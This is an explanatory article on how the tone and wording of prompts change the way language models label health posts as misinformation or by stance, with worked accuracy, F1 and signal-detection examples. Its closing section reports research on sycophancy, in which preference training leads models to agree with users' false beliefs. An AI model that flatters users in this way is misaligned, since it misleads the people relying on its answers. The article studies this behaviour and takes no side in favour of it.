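# How prompt tone and wording change the way language models classify health claims, and how to measure it

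## What it means to have a language model label a health claim

A large language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. Because it responds to almost any written request, researchers can use it to sort documents without first building a specialised classifier. They write instructions, paste in a social media post, and get back a category.

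Health researchers have taken up this method because they want to study millions of posts. For *The shifting landscape of vaccine discourse*, Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025) collected 18.7 million posts about vaccines from 2013 to 2022 and had Meta's Llama 3.3 label a random 240,000 of them as for or against vaccination. Labelling the rest would have cost too much, even with a model. *Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content*, a 2026 study of YouTube, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label 55,310 excerpts from video transcripts. Few teams of human coders could label that many. But a language model's label can depend on how the researcher phrased the request and which model they used, as well as on the post.

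### The labelling prompt

The full text that the researcher sends to the model is the labelling prompt. It has four parts, though published prompts often run them together. Haupt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Role-Playing Prompts on ChatGPT’s Misinformation Detection Accuracy*, used a conveniently plain one on tweets about COVID-19:

- an instruction, to judge whether the tweet contains misinformation;
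- a definition, "false or inaccurate information, especially that which is deliberately intended to deceive";
- a label set, here just "yes" and "no";
- the item, meaning the tweet itself.

In most of their runs, they also gave ChatGPT a persona. Only the item changes from one request to the next. The researcher writes the rest of the prompt once, and it affects every label in the dataset. Some researchers write it with great care. Annan, Eiden and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis and Hesitancy Analysis*, built their prompt from the definitions their human coders had used, and tried several versions on part of the data before choosing one.

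A label's construct is the property it should record, and a prompt can fail to describe that property correctly. Haupt and colleagues wanted to know whether a tweet contradicted the official position of scientific institutions as of January 2022. Their prompt used a definition from Google that mentions no institution or date and adds an intention to deceive, which is usually impossible to establish from a single tweet. The researchers therefore asked ChatGPT a slightly different question from the one they used to mark its answers.

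### Misinformation, stance and sentiment

A misinformation label is a judgement that an item makes a false or misleading claim. Researchers agree on little beyond that. *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a National Academies report, cites a review that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms in health research alone. The report's own definition covers information that "asserts or implies" something inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence "at the time". It leaves out intent because intent belongs to the person who shares the information and is hard to determine.

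The word "implies" can change how a claim is labeled. The committee's example is a *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of COVID deaths". The headline was true because the overwhelming majority of the most vulnerable people had been vaccinated by then, but opponents of vaccination shared it as proof that vaccines fail. A coder will flag the headline only if they consider what readers in that community took from it as well as what it literally states.

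A stance label records the position a writer takes, not whether the writer is right. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, define the task as deciding whether a writer is in favour of a given target, against it, or neutral towards it. The researcher chooses the target, and its wording can reverse the label. One of their example tweets reads "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!" Its writer is in favour of the target "legalization of abortion" but against the target "pro-life movement". The target can also be a whole claim. Gatto, Basak and colleagues (2024), in *Scope of Large Language Models for Mining Emerging Opinions*, labelled Reddit comments by whether the commenter agreed with the health claim in the post's title, such as the claim that long COVID changes the brain. They state that they were not checking whether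 the claims were true.

A label set with a single middle category combines texts that show the author is neutral with texts that give no clue to the author's stance. Mohammad and colleagues gave their coders a separate option for each when labeling tweets, and the coders chose the neutral option for less than 1% of them. Nearly everything in a single middle category may therefore be text that gives no evidence of stance.

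Sentiment is a separate property, the positive or negative feeling in the language. "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is positive about Bush, yet a reader can infer that its author is against Donald Trump. To test how well sentiment alone predicts stance, Mohammad and colleagues converted human sentiment labels into stance labels, using whichever rule worked best for each target. The result scored 57.2 out of 100 on a version of the F1 measure explained below, while a simple classifier they had trained directly on stance scored 69.0.

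*Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that people still confuse sentiment with stance. Annan and colleagues call their labels "sentiment", but their "positive" means a favourable opinion or experience of vaccines, which is closer to stance. Models make a similar mistake. One post in the Gyawali study was written by someone angry that the qualifying age for a vaccine kept going up, and it ended "KNOCK IT OFF". The human coders marked the writer as in favour of vaccines, but Llama 3.3 returned "against".

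One tweet in the Haupt study shows how close these categories are: "#Hydroxychloroquine is a safe drug." Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria medicine that many people promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. The tone is positive, and in September 2021 the person who posted the tweet very probably supported using the drug against COVID-19. Haupt and colleagues still coded it as "unaligned sentiment", an opinion out of line with public health guidance, rather than as misinformation. For this drug, they reserved the misinformation label for claims that it was an effective treatment for COVID-19, and this person claimed only that it is safe.

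That is defensible, since doctors do prescribe the drug for other illnesses. But the tweet is grammatically a statement of fact, so it is odd to call it an opinion. The same researchers coded another tweet as misinformation, in which a user wrote that officials oppose hydroxychloroquine only because drug companies cannot make money from it. That user did not state that the drug works either. The coders seem to have counted an implied claim in one case and not in the other, and a careful person applying the National Academies' "asserts or implies" could well label the safety tweet misinformation too.

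### Who decides what is false

Coders only need to understand the author to assign a stance label, but someone has to decide what is true before a claim can be labelled misinformation. Researchers mostly take that judgement from a health agency, professional fact-checkers, or coders who know the subject. Fact-checkers choose a claim worth checking, gather evidence on it and reach a verdict. Haupt and colleagues relied on the positions of bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They used those positions as of January 2022 because the training data for their version of ChatGPT ended around then.

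The date is necessary because evidence changes. At the start of the pandemic nobody knew whether hydroxychloroquine helped against COVID-19, and it took some months of studies to show that it did not. A hopeful post about the drug from March 2020 may have fit the evidence at the time and still count as false by the standard of 2022.

A researcher who writes only "according to health authorities" leaves out both the agency and the date, and either can change the label. For years a CDC web page told readers that research showed no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025), the CDC replaced this with a statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim". The next month, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) announced that its expert committee had again found no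 causal link. Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the CDC had edited its website again by July 2026 but kept that verdict. Under the rule "contradicts the CDC", the post "vaccines cause autism" would be misinformation in October 2025 and arguably not in December, although the science had not changed in between.

Expert coders may know things that ordinary annotators don't. Gatto and colleagues had paid crowd workers label 100 of their title and comment pairs, with three workers per pair, and found the majority label wrong for 33% of them, so they did the coding themselves. But expertise cannot settle every dispute. The National Academies committee describes a dispute over whether breast cancer screening should start at 40 or at 50. In peer-reviewed journals, each side has accused the other of spreading misinformation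 or recommending unethical actions. The data support either recommendation, depending on whether one cares more about missed cancers or about overdiagnosis.

### From collected posts to a published percentage

On 23 November 2022 X, formerly Twitter, ended its policy against COVID-19 misinformation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the impact of social media’s policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse*, asked whether anti-vaccine tweets then became more common, and compared the seven days before that date with the seven days after. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their procedure is typical:

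1. They took an existing collection of COVID-19 tweets and kept those that contained vaccine keywords, such as "vaccination", "moderna" and "vax".
2. They removed duplicates and tweets in other languages, then drew a sample by date and type of tweet. Retweets stayed in, on the assumption that people who retweet a post agree with it. This left 13,458 tweets.
3. They wrote a label set (pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine, neutral, no stance mentioned) and a definition for each label.
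4. They wrote the instruction, added examples, and had GPT-4o set out its reasoning and a confidence score along with each label.
5. They compared the model's labels with human ones, partly on tweets that experts had labelled for an earlier project.
6. They merged the three labels other than "anti-vaccine" and compared the anti-vaccine share in the two weeks.

The researcher chooses the wording at steps 1, 3 and 4. Step 5 depends on wording too, since human coders also work from written definitions.

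GPT-4o labelled 49.6% of the tweets anti-vaccine. The published counts imply a rise from about 43% in the first week to about 55% in the second. The study reports this as an odds ratio of 1.60, meaning the odds that a tweet was anti-vaccine were 1.6 times as high after the change. Li and colleagues do not claim that the policy caused the rise, because other things happened in the same two weeks. Thirty tweets with 50 or more retweets, together with those retweets, made up 40% of the data. Without them, the increase among retweets was no longer statistically significant, though the increase among original tweets was larger.

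The definition of "anti-vaccine" at step 3 covers people who oppose vaccination and people who doubt that vaccines are safe or effective, but also people who oppose compulsory vaccination, so a vaccinated person who dislikes mandates would count. GPT-4o also sorted the anti-vaccine tweets by theme, and opposition to mandates was the main theme of 29% of them before the change and 21% after. If the definition had excluded all of those tweets, the anti-vaccine share would still have risen, from roughly 30% to 43%, but the headline figure would have been about 12 points lower. The policy that X dropped concerned false claims, whereas the study measured stance. Because a person can oppose a mandate without saying anything false, none of these figures is a percentage of misinformation.

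### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and F1

To find out how good the labels are, researchers compare them with human labels for the same items. Haupt and colleagues sent each of 36 tweets to ChatGPT 30 times with the plain prompt described above, using GPT-3.5, a 2023 model that is now several generations old. Their percentages work out to these counts of answers:

| | ChatGPT: misinformation | ChatGPT: not misinformation | Total |
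|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: misinformation | 245 | 115 | 360 |
| Coders: not misinformation | 55 | 665 | 720 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the coders' labels: (245 + 665) / 1,080, or 84%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of misinformation that the model flags: 245 / 360, or 68%. It is unrelated to sensitivity to wording. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the model does not flag: 665 / 720, or 92%. Haupt and colleagues call the 68% "accuracy", but the standard term is sensitivity.

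Accuracy alone can flatter a model. One that answered "not misinformation" every time would be right in 67% of these cases and would catch nothing. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the model's positive labels that are correct (here 245 / 300, or 82%):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

For the table, this gives 0.74. F1 is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. In Li and colleagues' test on expert-labelled tweets, GPT-4o identified anti-vaccine stance with a precision of 0.951 and a sensitivity of 0.824, which gives an F1 of 0.883. It missed about 18 of every 100 anti-vaccine tweets, and about 5 of every 100 tweets it labelled anti-vaccine were not.

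How much these errors distort a published percentage depends on how common the labeled category is. A third of the Haupt tweets contained misinformation. If only 50 posts in 1,000 did, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would catch 34 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 73 of the other 950. The researcher would then report nearly 11% misinformation when the true rate was 5%.

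A single score hides even more when there are three or more labels. In the study by Gyawali and colleagues, Llama 3.3 agreed with the human coders on 66% of a 500-post sample. It found 93% of the posts against vaccines but only 23% of the neutral ones, and the coders agreed with only 55% of its "against" labels. A count of its labels would therefore overstate opposition to vaccines. The researchers used the labels to follow the direction of change from month to month and warned against reading the shares as precise. Following the trend this way is reasonable as long as the model's errors stay much the same from 2013 to 2022.

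## Which changes of wording should leave the label unchanged

Two researchers who want the same labels for the same posts will seldom write the same prompt. Some differences between their prompts are trivial, while others give the model a different task. Researchers have to specify which differences should change the label before they can call a model too sensitive to wording.

An invented post reads, "Got my flu shot on Monday, had the flu by Thursday. Funny how nobody warns you about that." Injected flu vaccines contain no live virus and cannot cause flu, but the writer may well have caught it from someone that week. A researcher might start with this prompt: "Does the post below contain misinformation, meaning a claim about vaccines that is false by current medical evidence? Answer yes or no." Each row of the table changes only one part of the prompt or post.

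| Change | Before | After | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and punctuation | Answer yes or no. | ANSWER (yes/no): | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Does the post below contain misinformation | Decide whether the following post contains misinformation | Yes |
| Polite tone | Does the post below contain | Would you kindly tell me whether the post below contains | Disputed |
| Alarmed tone | (nothing before the question) | These posts are spreading fast and we are very worried! | Disputed |
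| Suspicious tone | (nothing before the question) | Something about this post seems off. | Disputed |
| Leading wording | (nothing before the question) | Explain why this post is false. | No, but the correct label is the same |
| Assigned role: expert | (no role) | You are a public health expert. | Depends on the rest of the prompt |
| Assigned role: type of person | (no role) | Answer as a parent who distrusts vaccines would. | No |
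| Definition | false by current medical evidence | false or misleading by current medical evidence | No |
| Label set | yes or no | yes, no or unsure | No |
| Tone inside the item | Got my flu shot on Monday, had the flu by Thursday. | FLU SHOT MONDAY. FLU BY THURSDAY!!! | Yes, but about a different text |

### The same-question test

A change of wording should leave the label unchanged if a careful human coder would read both prompts as the same question. A person can apply this test by comparing the two prompts, without knowing the correct label.

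Researchers already check whether reworded questions keep the same meaning. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators went through 1,072 pairs of reworded questions and marked whether the two "ask the exact same thing", meaning that a person could swap one for the other and still want the same answer. They agreed with an automatic check on 97% to 98% of pairs. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) has stricter written criteria: each question must entail the other, both must have the same correct answer, and the new version must not add assumptions.

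Labelling instructions are harder to match than factual questions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask a model to grade pieces of text. Their annotators rated how far pairs of these prompts required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. Subasic and colleagues treat one pair, "Is the response understandable?" and "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?", as having the same content. But "clear and easy" names two requirements, and a strict coder could pass a response on one and fail it on the other. Since prompts can match more or less closely, a researcher should decide how much difference to accept before looking at the labels.

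Changes of layout and ordinary paraphrases should leave the label unchanged, but they sometimes change a model's output. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested rewordings of a prompt about investors that were meant to keep its meaning. Turning verbs into nouns, as in "make a decision on whether" for "decide whether", moved the result by 16.5 percentage points. Swapping in synonyms moved it by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

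Changing the definition changes the question, so the labels may change and often should, but the direction of the change can still be checked. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, separates invariance tests, where the label should stay the same, from directional expectation tests, where it should change in a particular direction. Any post that makes a false claim also makes a "false or misleading" one, so widening the definition from the first to the second can change the correct label from "no" to "yes" but never from "yes" to "no". A model that answers "yes" under the narrow definition and "no" under the wide one has made at least one mistake, even though the two questions differ.

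Changing the label set is different, because it may remove the label that fits a message. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) sorted messages about HPV vaccination into anti, pro, neutral, mixed and irrelevant. Without "mixed", a message that praised the vaccine and complained about its side effects would have had to go into another category. The human coders at least chose from the same five options as the models.

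### Harder cases

Swapping "misleading" for "false" can change the label, though a researcher might do it without much thought because the words seem so close. The writer of the flu post reports two events, and both may have happened. A coder looking for false statements could reasonably answer "no", while one looking for misleading statements would answer "yes", because readers will conclude that the shot caused the flu. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer posts on Reddit, has to separate "unsupported or misleading medical claims" from questions, personal experiences and legitimate information. The flu post is both a personal experience and misleading, so even with that fuller wording a coder would have to choose between two categories.

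Read literally, "Is this dangerous misinformation?" asks whether a post is both misinformation and dangerous. A post claiming that Edward Jenner, the English doctor who pioneered smallpox vaccination, was French is misinformation, but it will hurt nobody. On this reading, adding "dangerous" should leave fewer posts with a "yes". But a researcher may add the word only because they are worried, and a coder may take it as a request not to let any misinformation through and answer "yes" more often. If the count goes up, the model has not treated "dangerous" as an extra condition.

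"Against vaccines" and "critical of vaccine mandates" are different categories, even though Li and colleagues' definition of "anti-vaccine" included both. Some vaccinated people oppose mandates, and some opponents of vaccines never mention mandates, so we can't say whether switching from one wording to the other should raise or lower the percentage of texts that get the label. A difference between the two percentages is not evidence that the model is inconsistent.

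Roles are a harder case because some add a point of view. Subasic and colleagues list "You are an expert evaluator" and "Act as a judge" among the surface differences between prompts with the same meaning, which seems right for titles that add no point of view. But "Answer as a parent who distrusts vaccines would" asks the model to predict somebody's opinion. If such a parent would see nothing wrong with the flu post, then "no" is the correct answer, whatever the medical evidence.

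The public health expert role falls in between. The starting prompt already defines the standard as current medical evidence, so the role adds almost nothing. If the researcher deletes that definition, the role becomes the only clue to whose standard applies. Whether a change is harmless therefore depends on the rest of the prompt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 prompts built from six components. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with human coders by about 3 percentage points, and a role instruction raised it by about 1.

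The test has a limit when the wording is leading. "Explain why this post is false" assumes the answer, so it doesn't ask the same thing as a neutral question, yet the correct label stays the same because the researcher's opinion isn't evidence about flu vaccines. If the model changes its label to match the suggestion, both the prompt and the model are at fault. A suspicious tone can easily create the same problem, since it is hard to sound suspicious of a post without hinting that something is wrong with it.

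When the tone changes in the item rather than in the prompt, the coder has to compare two posts. Capital letters and exclamation marks add no new claim to the flu post, so a label that records false statements should stay the same. A stance label might reasonably change, because anger is sometimes good evidence of what a writer thinks. The answer is less clear for definitions that count implied claims, because the shouted version may push readers harder towards the conclusion that the shot caused the flu, and a coder could give some weight to that.

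### Two readings of tone

One view is that tone should not affect the label because it does not change the question. "Does this post contain misinformation?" and "Would you kindly tell me whether this post contains misinformation?" have the same answer, and the second only adds courtesy. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) tested this kind of wording on multiple-choice questions at five levels of politeness. The politest prompts included "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the rudest included "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", an insult that does not change which option is correct.

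The results for such questions mostly fit that view. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very polite with very rude prompts on three models and found accuracy differences of around one or two percentage points, most of them not statistically significant. Rudeness did seem to lower accuracy slightly, and the neutral or very polite version scored higher in 27 of the 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts.

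But those questions had a known correct answer. A coder who labels misinformation must also decide how much doubt is too much, and may infer this from the tone of the instructions. If a supervisor hands over some posts and says, clearly upset, that people are getting hurt by them, a sensible coder would probably flag more of the borderline ones, assuming the supervisor would prefer a few false alarms to missing something. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners work out what speakers want partly from how they put things. Subasic and colleagues offer this as one reason a model might respond to more than the literal content of a prompt. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, likewise note that a minor rephrasing can change how strict the criteria seem.

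Survey researchers have known of a similar effect since the 1940s. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. People are readier to answer "no" to "forbid" than "yes" to "allow", although both answers would permit the advertisements. *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (2006) reports ten experiments on the cause and finds that the two questions measure the same attitude, but respondents convert it into a "yes" or a "no" differently. An alarmed prompt could affect a model in a similar way. The model might find the flu post exactly as doubtful as before but need less doubt to answer "yes".

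Politeness and rudeness probably shouldn't change the label, because they give a coder no information about whether a miss is worse than a false alarm. An alarmed or suspicious tone can give that information, but only if the prompt doesn't specify how strict to be. If the researcher adds "If you are unsure, answer no", a careful coder can follow that rule and has no reason to guess from the tone.

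### When a changed label is an error

If two prompts ask the same question about a post that has one correct label, and the model gives a different label for each prompt, at least one of those labels is wrong. The researcher can tell this even without knowing which label is wrong.

Some posts have no clear answer under the definition, and the flu post may be one of them. A change of label on such a post points to a gap in the instructions as much as to a fault in the model. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) recommends written guidelines with definitions, examples and rules for ambiguous cases, so that any coder, human or model, has enough information to label a text. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (American Association for Public Opinion Research, 2026) warns that when small changes make a large difference, the task itself may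 be flawed.

Human coders also change their labels when instructions are reworded. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier project in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In their own study, ten freelance annotators working from reworded instructions reached 0.80 on average. Five models averaged 0.89 when they received identical prompts again, but only 0.31 across the "understandable" question and its four rewordings. It would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model when people don't achieve it, but the models' drop is far larger than the drop among human annotators.

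A label that changes with an alarmed tone is harder to judge. Unless the prompt specified how strict to be, the researcher can report that the label is sensitive to tone but should hesitate to call the change an error. The researcher could also give both versions to human coders and see whether their labels change too, since people and models don't always respond to a change in the same way. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, compared labels for offensive language and hate speech in tweets when the two labels were requested together and when they were requested separately. Requesting both together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 percentage points and raised the models' share by nearly 3.

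### Stability, reliability and validity

A labeller is reliable if it gives the same labels when the researcher sends the identical prompt again. It is stable if its labels also stay the same across different prompts that ask the same question. Its labels are valid if they measure what the researcher intended to measure. Terminology varies between sources. Barrie and colleagues count repeated runs as part of stability, while AAPOR discusses changes of wording under "sensitivity". AAPOR also has a separate criterion, "performance", for how well a tool does its task, for example how closely its labels match human labels.

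Reiter and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model gave both labels at once, saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and had to state its confidence. Agreement was highest across repeated runs (median kappa 0.91), lower across designs (0.76) and lowest with the majority of human coders (0.54). The researchers kept the definitions and basic instructions constant, so the study did not test wording. Still, repeating only one setup would have made the labels look reliable, even though the share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% depending on the model and design.

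A model can give the same label under every prompt and still be wrong. For example, a model that treats every mention of a side effect as misinformation would label 100 accurate posts about sore arms after a flu shot as misinformation under every prompt tested. Its flip rate, the share of items whose label differs between two prompt variants, would be zero, and so would its accuracy on those posts. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of prompt sensitivity under which a model that always returns the same wrong answer deliberately counts as having low sensitivity.

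Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found something close to this in real data. They had a model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI for how much concern the writers showed about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly (above 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement), but the scores barely correlated with the same organisations' answers to a survey on the same subjects (0.03 to 0.18). Because an organisation may sound more worried in public than it is, the survey can't be used to check whether the model scored the texts correctly. The scores could describe the submissions fairly and still be poor measures of the attitudes behind them.

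In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) had two models grade 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale of truthfulness, using 20 prompts with the same meaning. The models matched the fact-checkers' exact grade only about 30% of the time, and accuracy hardly varied from prompt to prompt. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency", meaning that the models give the same wrong answer however they are asked. The figures support only part of that claim, because the models often graded the same statement differently when the prompt changed. Any two prompts produced the same grade for only 46% to 71% of the statements.

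## Why a change of words can change the label

Human coders can recognize that two differently worded instructions mean the same thing and ignore the difference in wording, but a language model calculates its answer from the wording itself. Barrie and colleagues explain that even when the researcher permits only two labels, the model has no internal table of labels to consult. It predicts the next piece of text, as it would when writing a story.

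*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a language model gets from a prompt to a label. The software splits the labelling prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model processes the tokens in several dozen layers, and each layer computes a set of numbers, called an internal state, for every token. The state for one token can draw on all earlier tokens but not on later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the state at the end of the prompt to score every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the permitted labels are "yes" and "no", the label depends on the probabilities of those two words, which depend on everything in the prompt, including the definition, the post and any remark about how worrying the post is.

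Two prompts with the same meaning could still lead to the same probabilities if the model brought their internal states together along the way. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found the opposite in models of up to 4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They put the same questions into 12 templates and measured the distance between the resulting states. In Llama 3.2 3B, it grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70. They also derived an approximate ceiling on how far the log-probability of an answer can move:

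change in log-probability ≤ steepness × distance between the states

Steepness here means how fast the log-probability responds to a small change in the state. A high upper bound allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one, so the formula alone explains little. Liu and Chu's experiment is better evidence. When they forced the distance between states to zero at one layer, the models became less sensitive to the template. They also found that typing errors moved the states further than stray spaces and punctuation did, while synonyms moved them least. A typing error changes how the software splits the word into tokens, even though the question stays the same.

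### Borderline posts and clear ones

Suppose a model gives "yes, this is misinformation" a probability of p, and "no" the rest. The odds of "yes" are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With two answers, the log-odds equal the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", so we can describe the effect of a new wording as an amount added or subtracted. Here the new wording subtracts 0.4 from each of two posts:

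| | Borderline post | Clear post |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before | 55% | 95% |
| Log-odds before | 0.20 | 2.94 |
| Log-odds after | −0.20 | 2.54 |
| Probability of "yes" after | 45% | 93% |
| Most probable label | changes to "no" | stays "yes" |

The wording shifted both posts' scores by the same amount, but only one label changed. For a small shift, the probability changes by roughly the shift multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. That multiplier is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.05 at 95%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility* when they ran identical prompts 50 times. The scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 20% and 80%.

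Real rewordings won't shift every post by the same amount. Still, almost any prompt will look stable when tested on blatant hoaxes and plain facts, but not when tested on ambiguous anecdotes like the flu post in the previous section.

Some shifts in log-odds are justified. If one prompt says that 50% of the posts are misinformation and another says 40%, a rational judge would subtract 0.405 from the log-odds of every post, almost exactly the amount in the example. Laubrock tested stated rates on six open models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The base models, which had learned only to predict text, moved their log-odds by less than the stated rate warranted. After further training as assistants, most moved them by more than it warranted. An alarmed remark such as "these posts are spreading fast" may work as a vague statement about how common misinformation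 is, but this is a guess, since Laubrock tested explicit rates.

### When the identical prompt gives two labels

Labels can also change when the wording stays the same. Many systems draw the next token at random from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the borderline post gets "yes" in about 55 runs out of 100. At 0.5, the log-odds double, which raises the count to about 60. At 0, the system always takes the most probable token, so the post gets "yes" every time.

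This randomness can hide an effect of wording. At temperature 1, two runs of the original prompt would disagree about the borderline post 49.5% of the time, while a run of the original and a run of the reworded prompt would disagree 50.5% of the time. A researcher who ran each prompt once could not tell whether the wording or the random draw had changed this post's label.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove all the variation, because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to the way servers process several users' requests in one batch, since the number of requests changes the order of the additions. The company's researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different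 responses. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Such differences have many more chances to build up when a model writes out its reasoning first than when it gives only a one-word label. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across hardware set-ups with a standard deviation of up to 9%, even though the model always took the most probable token. More precise arithmetic almost eliminated the variation.

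### A moved threshold or poorer discrimination

In a hypothetical set of 100 false posts and 100 true ones, a model with a neutral prompt flags 80 of the false posts and 10 of the true ones as misinformation. With a suspicious prompt, it flags 90 and 25. Accuracy falls only from 85% to 82.5%, but the apparent share of misinformation rises from 45% to 57.5%. The true share is 50%, so the neutral prompt gives an underestimate and the suspicious prompt gives an overestimate.

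The suspicious prompt may have lowered the amount of evidence the model needs before it answers "yes", or it may have made the model worse at telling false posts from true ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, has a separate measure for each. H is the share of false posts flagged, F is the share of true posts flagged, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

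d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, while a lower c means a lower threshold, so the model flags claims more readily. The table's last two rows show what would happen if essentially only d′ or only c had changed.

| | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Accuracy | Apparent share | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 80 | 10 | 85% | 45% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
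| Suspicious prompt | 90 | 25 | 82.5% | 57.5% | 1.96 | −0.30 |
| Lower threshold only | 90 | 20 | 85% | 55% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Poorer discrimination only | 70 | 17 | 76.5% | 43.5% | 1.48 | 0.21 |

The suspicious prompt mostly moved the threshold. It also flagged five more true posts than a change in threshold alone would have, which suggests the model became slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones. With only 100 true posts, though, that difference could easily be chance.

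A change in the threshold for labelling a post misinformation can add ten points to the published percentage of such posts without changing accuracy. Most research on tone measures accuracy, so it can miss this effect. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), for example, reports that fixed emotional openings usually change average accuracy only a little. That is reassuring for someone who wants correct answers to exam questions, but it doesn't show that the number of posts labelled misinformation would stay the same.

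The best evidence that prompts mainly move thresholds concerns refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. They counted a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. All 13 models had a lower threshold for refusing under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, with average c values of 0.30 and 0.55 respectively. The kind of prompt explained 29% of the variation in threshold not explained by other factors, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in discrimination. However, the prompts differed in the priorities they set, not just in tone, and the three most advanced models responded to only 28 to 30 requests each.

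A model can label badly because its threshold is misplaced or because it ranks the items in the wrong order. In a pilot study, Laubrock had four commercial models judge whether chat messages came from a person or an AI, and none labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. In its confidence ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a random AI message as more likely to be AI than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, so it could partly tell them apart, but its threshold for answering "AI" was too high. GPT-5.4-mini did so only 20% to 34% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Changing its threshold would not fix this, because it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI than the AI-written ones.

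A model's apparent threshold may also be a preference for one answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question, for instance by asking whether it was unwise. Some models mostly answered "no" to both. In health labelling, such a model would label few posts as misinformation when asked "Is this post false?" and many when asked "Is this post accurate?"

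### Training that rewards agreement

Developers usually train language models partly on people's preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting which ones raters prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that score highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, if answers that agree with users' false beliefs score higher on average than answers that correct them, a small amount of this training makes the model agree with those beliefs more often.

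They then checked how often agreement scores higher. They added remarks to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreement had a higher average score than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

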